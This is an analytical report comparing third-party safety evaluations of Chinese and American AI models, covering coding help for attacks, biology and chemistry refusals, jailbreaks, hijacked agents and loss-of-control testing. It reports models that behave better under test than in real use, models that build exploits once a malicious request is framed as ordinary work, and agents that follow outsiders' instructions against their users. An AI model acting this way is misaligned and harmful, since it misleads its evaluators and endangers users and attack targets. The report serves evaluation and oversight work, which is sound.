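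Good results also don't prove that the developer tested the model. A model could do well in tests because the company trained it on carefully filtered data, or on the answers of a rival's cautious model, even if the company never red-teamed it. Some models also behave better in tests than in real use. CAICT's January 2026 report cites research that found this in reasoning models with 32 to 671 billion parameters and in agents with memory.

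### Help with hacking

CAICT tested 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). It built the test set of more than 15,000 items from fragments of open-source projects in nine programming languages. CAICT rated one model as "controllable risk", three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

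CAICT published the full results in November 2025, and AI Safety in China summarised them. Non-experts who described what they wanted got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. Against more advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose 53.7% of the time.

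CAICT mostly did not disclose which model got which result, probably because it depends on companies to take part in the tests, which it organises with AIIA, and a public list of the worst models would give them a reason to stay away. But DeepSeek and Zhipu had only six models between them, so at least five of the 11 models rated medium or high risk must be Alibaba's Qwen models. The totals don't support a similar conclusion about DeepSeek or Zhipu, whose models could account for all four of the better ratings. Without the names, readers also can't tell whether the weakest models came out before or after their developers signed the pledge.

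CAICT drafted the pledge and still promotes it, so it has an interest in the signatories looking responsible. That makes its unflattering results more believable. But this test included no American models, so it can't show whether Chinese coding models are worse than others.

The American tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model that Zhipu released that June. The model refused most of 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten exploit-development tasks, each lasting up to 300 turns. The safeguards apparently respond more to malicious wording than to the work itself. This is hard to fix without hindering defenders, who also write exploits to check whether a flaw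 is dangerous.

GLM-5.2 was less capable at this work than the leading American models, scoring 21.4% on the full exploit benchmark against 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, Zhipu has since released the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, after a delay.

Moonshot, which was not among the first seventeen signatories, has the same problem. In a joint assessment, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop the model from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. Kimi K3 also outperformed GLM-5.2 on their preliminary cyber tests.

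### Biology and chemistry

The widest set of results on frontier risks comes from Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It covers 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the safest model families were from American companies. Concordia AI campaigns for more attention to these risks, so it has some interest in alarming results, but it has no obvious interest in flattering American companies.

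Concordia AI reported these safety results for the models it tested, American ones included:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusal of harmful biology prompts | 40% refused over 80% of prompts | 35% refused under 50% |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusal of harmful biology prompts | 15% refused over 80% | 35% refused under 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusal of harmful chemistry prompts | 30% refused over 80% | 25% refused under 40% |
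| StrongReject | Resistance to 31 jailbreak methods | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

The two biology benchmarks gave very different results, so a developer could look careful or careless depending on which one it reported. Open-weight models were generally about as safe as proprietary ones but scored notably lower on biology.

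CAISI's results for biology fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models compared, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, but much more often than the American models. CAISI scored how fully the models answered, not whether the answers were correct, so the results measure willingness to help more than danger. They are still useful for DeepSeek V4, because the Future of Life Institute found no published tests of that model for dangerous capabilities.

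### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

No Chinese signatory's models consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject; only the GPT and Claude families did. GLM-5.2, which came out later, did better against the public jailbreaks that CAISI tried. Those jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, not more.

CAICT has published a few results of its own on manipulation. It found that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often under attack, which could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. Users can read R1's reasoning as well as its answer, so a filter that checks only the answer would miss this material.

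Agents can also be hijacked, meaning that an outsider gets an agent to work against its user. DeepSeek-based agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, according to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a review for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did far better in CAISI's tests, where none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. When CAISI used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. DeepSeek and Zhipu both signed the pledge, so these differences suggest that signing it does not bring companies up to a common standard.

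CAICT's results for the first quarter of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. AI Safety in China reported that the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. GLM-5.2 similarly refused to discuss attacks but agreed to build exploits. A red team that only reads a model's answers would miss this weakness, so companies that sell agents also need to test what the agents do.

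### Loss of control and CAICT's new benchmark

In the original AI Safety Benchmark, CAICT scored models' answers on more than 30 types of safety problem under three headings: legal and moral red lines, data security, and social ethics. These headings fit the Chinese focus on compliance. In its November 2025 report, CAICT observed that Chinese evaluations concentrate on domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions.

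Version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, is closer to the foreign approach. It adds tests for frontier risks (self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields), for agents, and for particular settings such as energy, finance and transport. The frontier tests go well beyond the testing commitment, which CAICT had drafted little more than a year earlier.

The results CAICT has published so far cover much less than the new benchmark does. In 2025 it released results only on coding models and hallucination. In the hallucination tests, more than 10% of language models' outputs and more than 30% of multimodal models' outputs contained falsehoods. Ding had concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but he had missed the coding tests and has since corrected himself. Concordia AI still considers the 2025 results narrower than the original framework.

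CAICT invited companies to register their models for the next round, in June and July 2026, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. The announced categories included coding models, AI smartphones and automated tests of agents, but covered only part of version 2.0. In April, Concordia AI thought it was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks and publish the results. Registration is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to register.

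Some of the delay may be because CAICT ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. The harm would be very severe but seems unlikely to CAICT in the near term. Concordia AI is more worried and treats the honesty scores in the table as an early warning, since a dishonest model could misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

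### Are the models becoming riskier?

Concordia AI gives each model a capability score, for what it can do in a dangerous field, and a safety score, for how well its safeguards work and how honest it is. It combines them in a risk index, which is highest for models with high capability and low safety scores. In the year before the first report, the highest index of any model rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control.

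The signatories did not all follow that trend. The risk indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early in the cyber, biological and chemical domains, then fell. The index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biology. The GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four domains.

A rising index is poor evidence of bad testing, because a model's score worsens if it becomes more skilled while its safeguards stay the same. Skills were improving quickly, with the top score on one test of exploiting software vulnerabilities rising from 55.4 to 91.7 within a year. The index still fell for DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, probably because their safeguards improved. These falls happened during the pledge's first year, but new national rules and ordinary competition could have produced the same improvement.

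In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a second version of the platform in July, so part of the change may come from the new method, and the new figures may not be comparable with the 2025 percentages.

### How fair are the comparisons with American models?

Concordia AI and CAISI each give Chinese and American models the same questions, but CAISI sets up the two groups of models differently. In its safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models through cloud services with the developers' extra filters switched on, while it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without added filters. This is a fair test of what someone can get from a downloaded copy, but Zhipu's or DeepSeek's own service might block more. The results understate what a determined attacker could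 get, because CAISI did not test copies whose refusals had been removed.

CAISI is also part of a government that sees Chinese AI as a rival. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published in September 2025, CAISI warned that their security shortcomings and censorship could threaten American national security. CAISI was more balanced in its assessment of GLM-5.2, crediting Zhipu for the model's resistance to hijacking. It also noted that Zhipu had published no benchmark results of its own on the model's safeguards, agent security or hacking ability.

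CAISI's dedicated evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 matching American models that were about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. This discrepancy is a reason to have outsiders check companies' safety scores too.

Remler's *Red Lines* has an openly political purpose, which is to assess Chinese AI as a threat to American security. It reports that DeepSeek R1 refused harmful cyber requests less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5. R1's age doesn't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4o is older. Remler also concludes that Chinese developers "systematically underinvest in guardrails", but R1's refusal rate can't establish how much effort a whole industry makes.

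Remler's comparison of hacking skills is weaker still. It combines Concordia AI's standardised tests with CAISI's results and with scores that Anthropic and xAI obtained using their own tools on smaller sets of tasks. Some of the American lead could come from better tools or easier tasks. He says that independent evaluations of Chinese systems are scarce, and his chart has no scores for DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.
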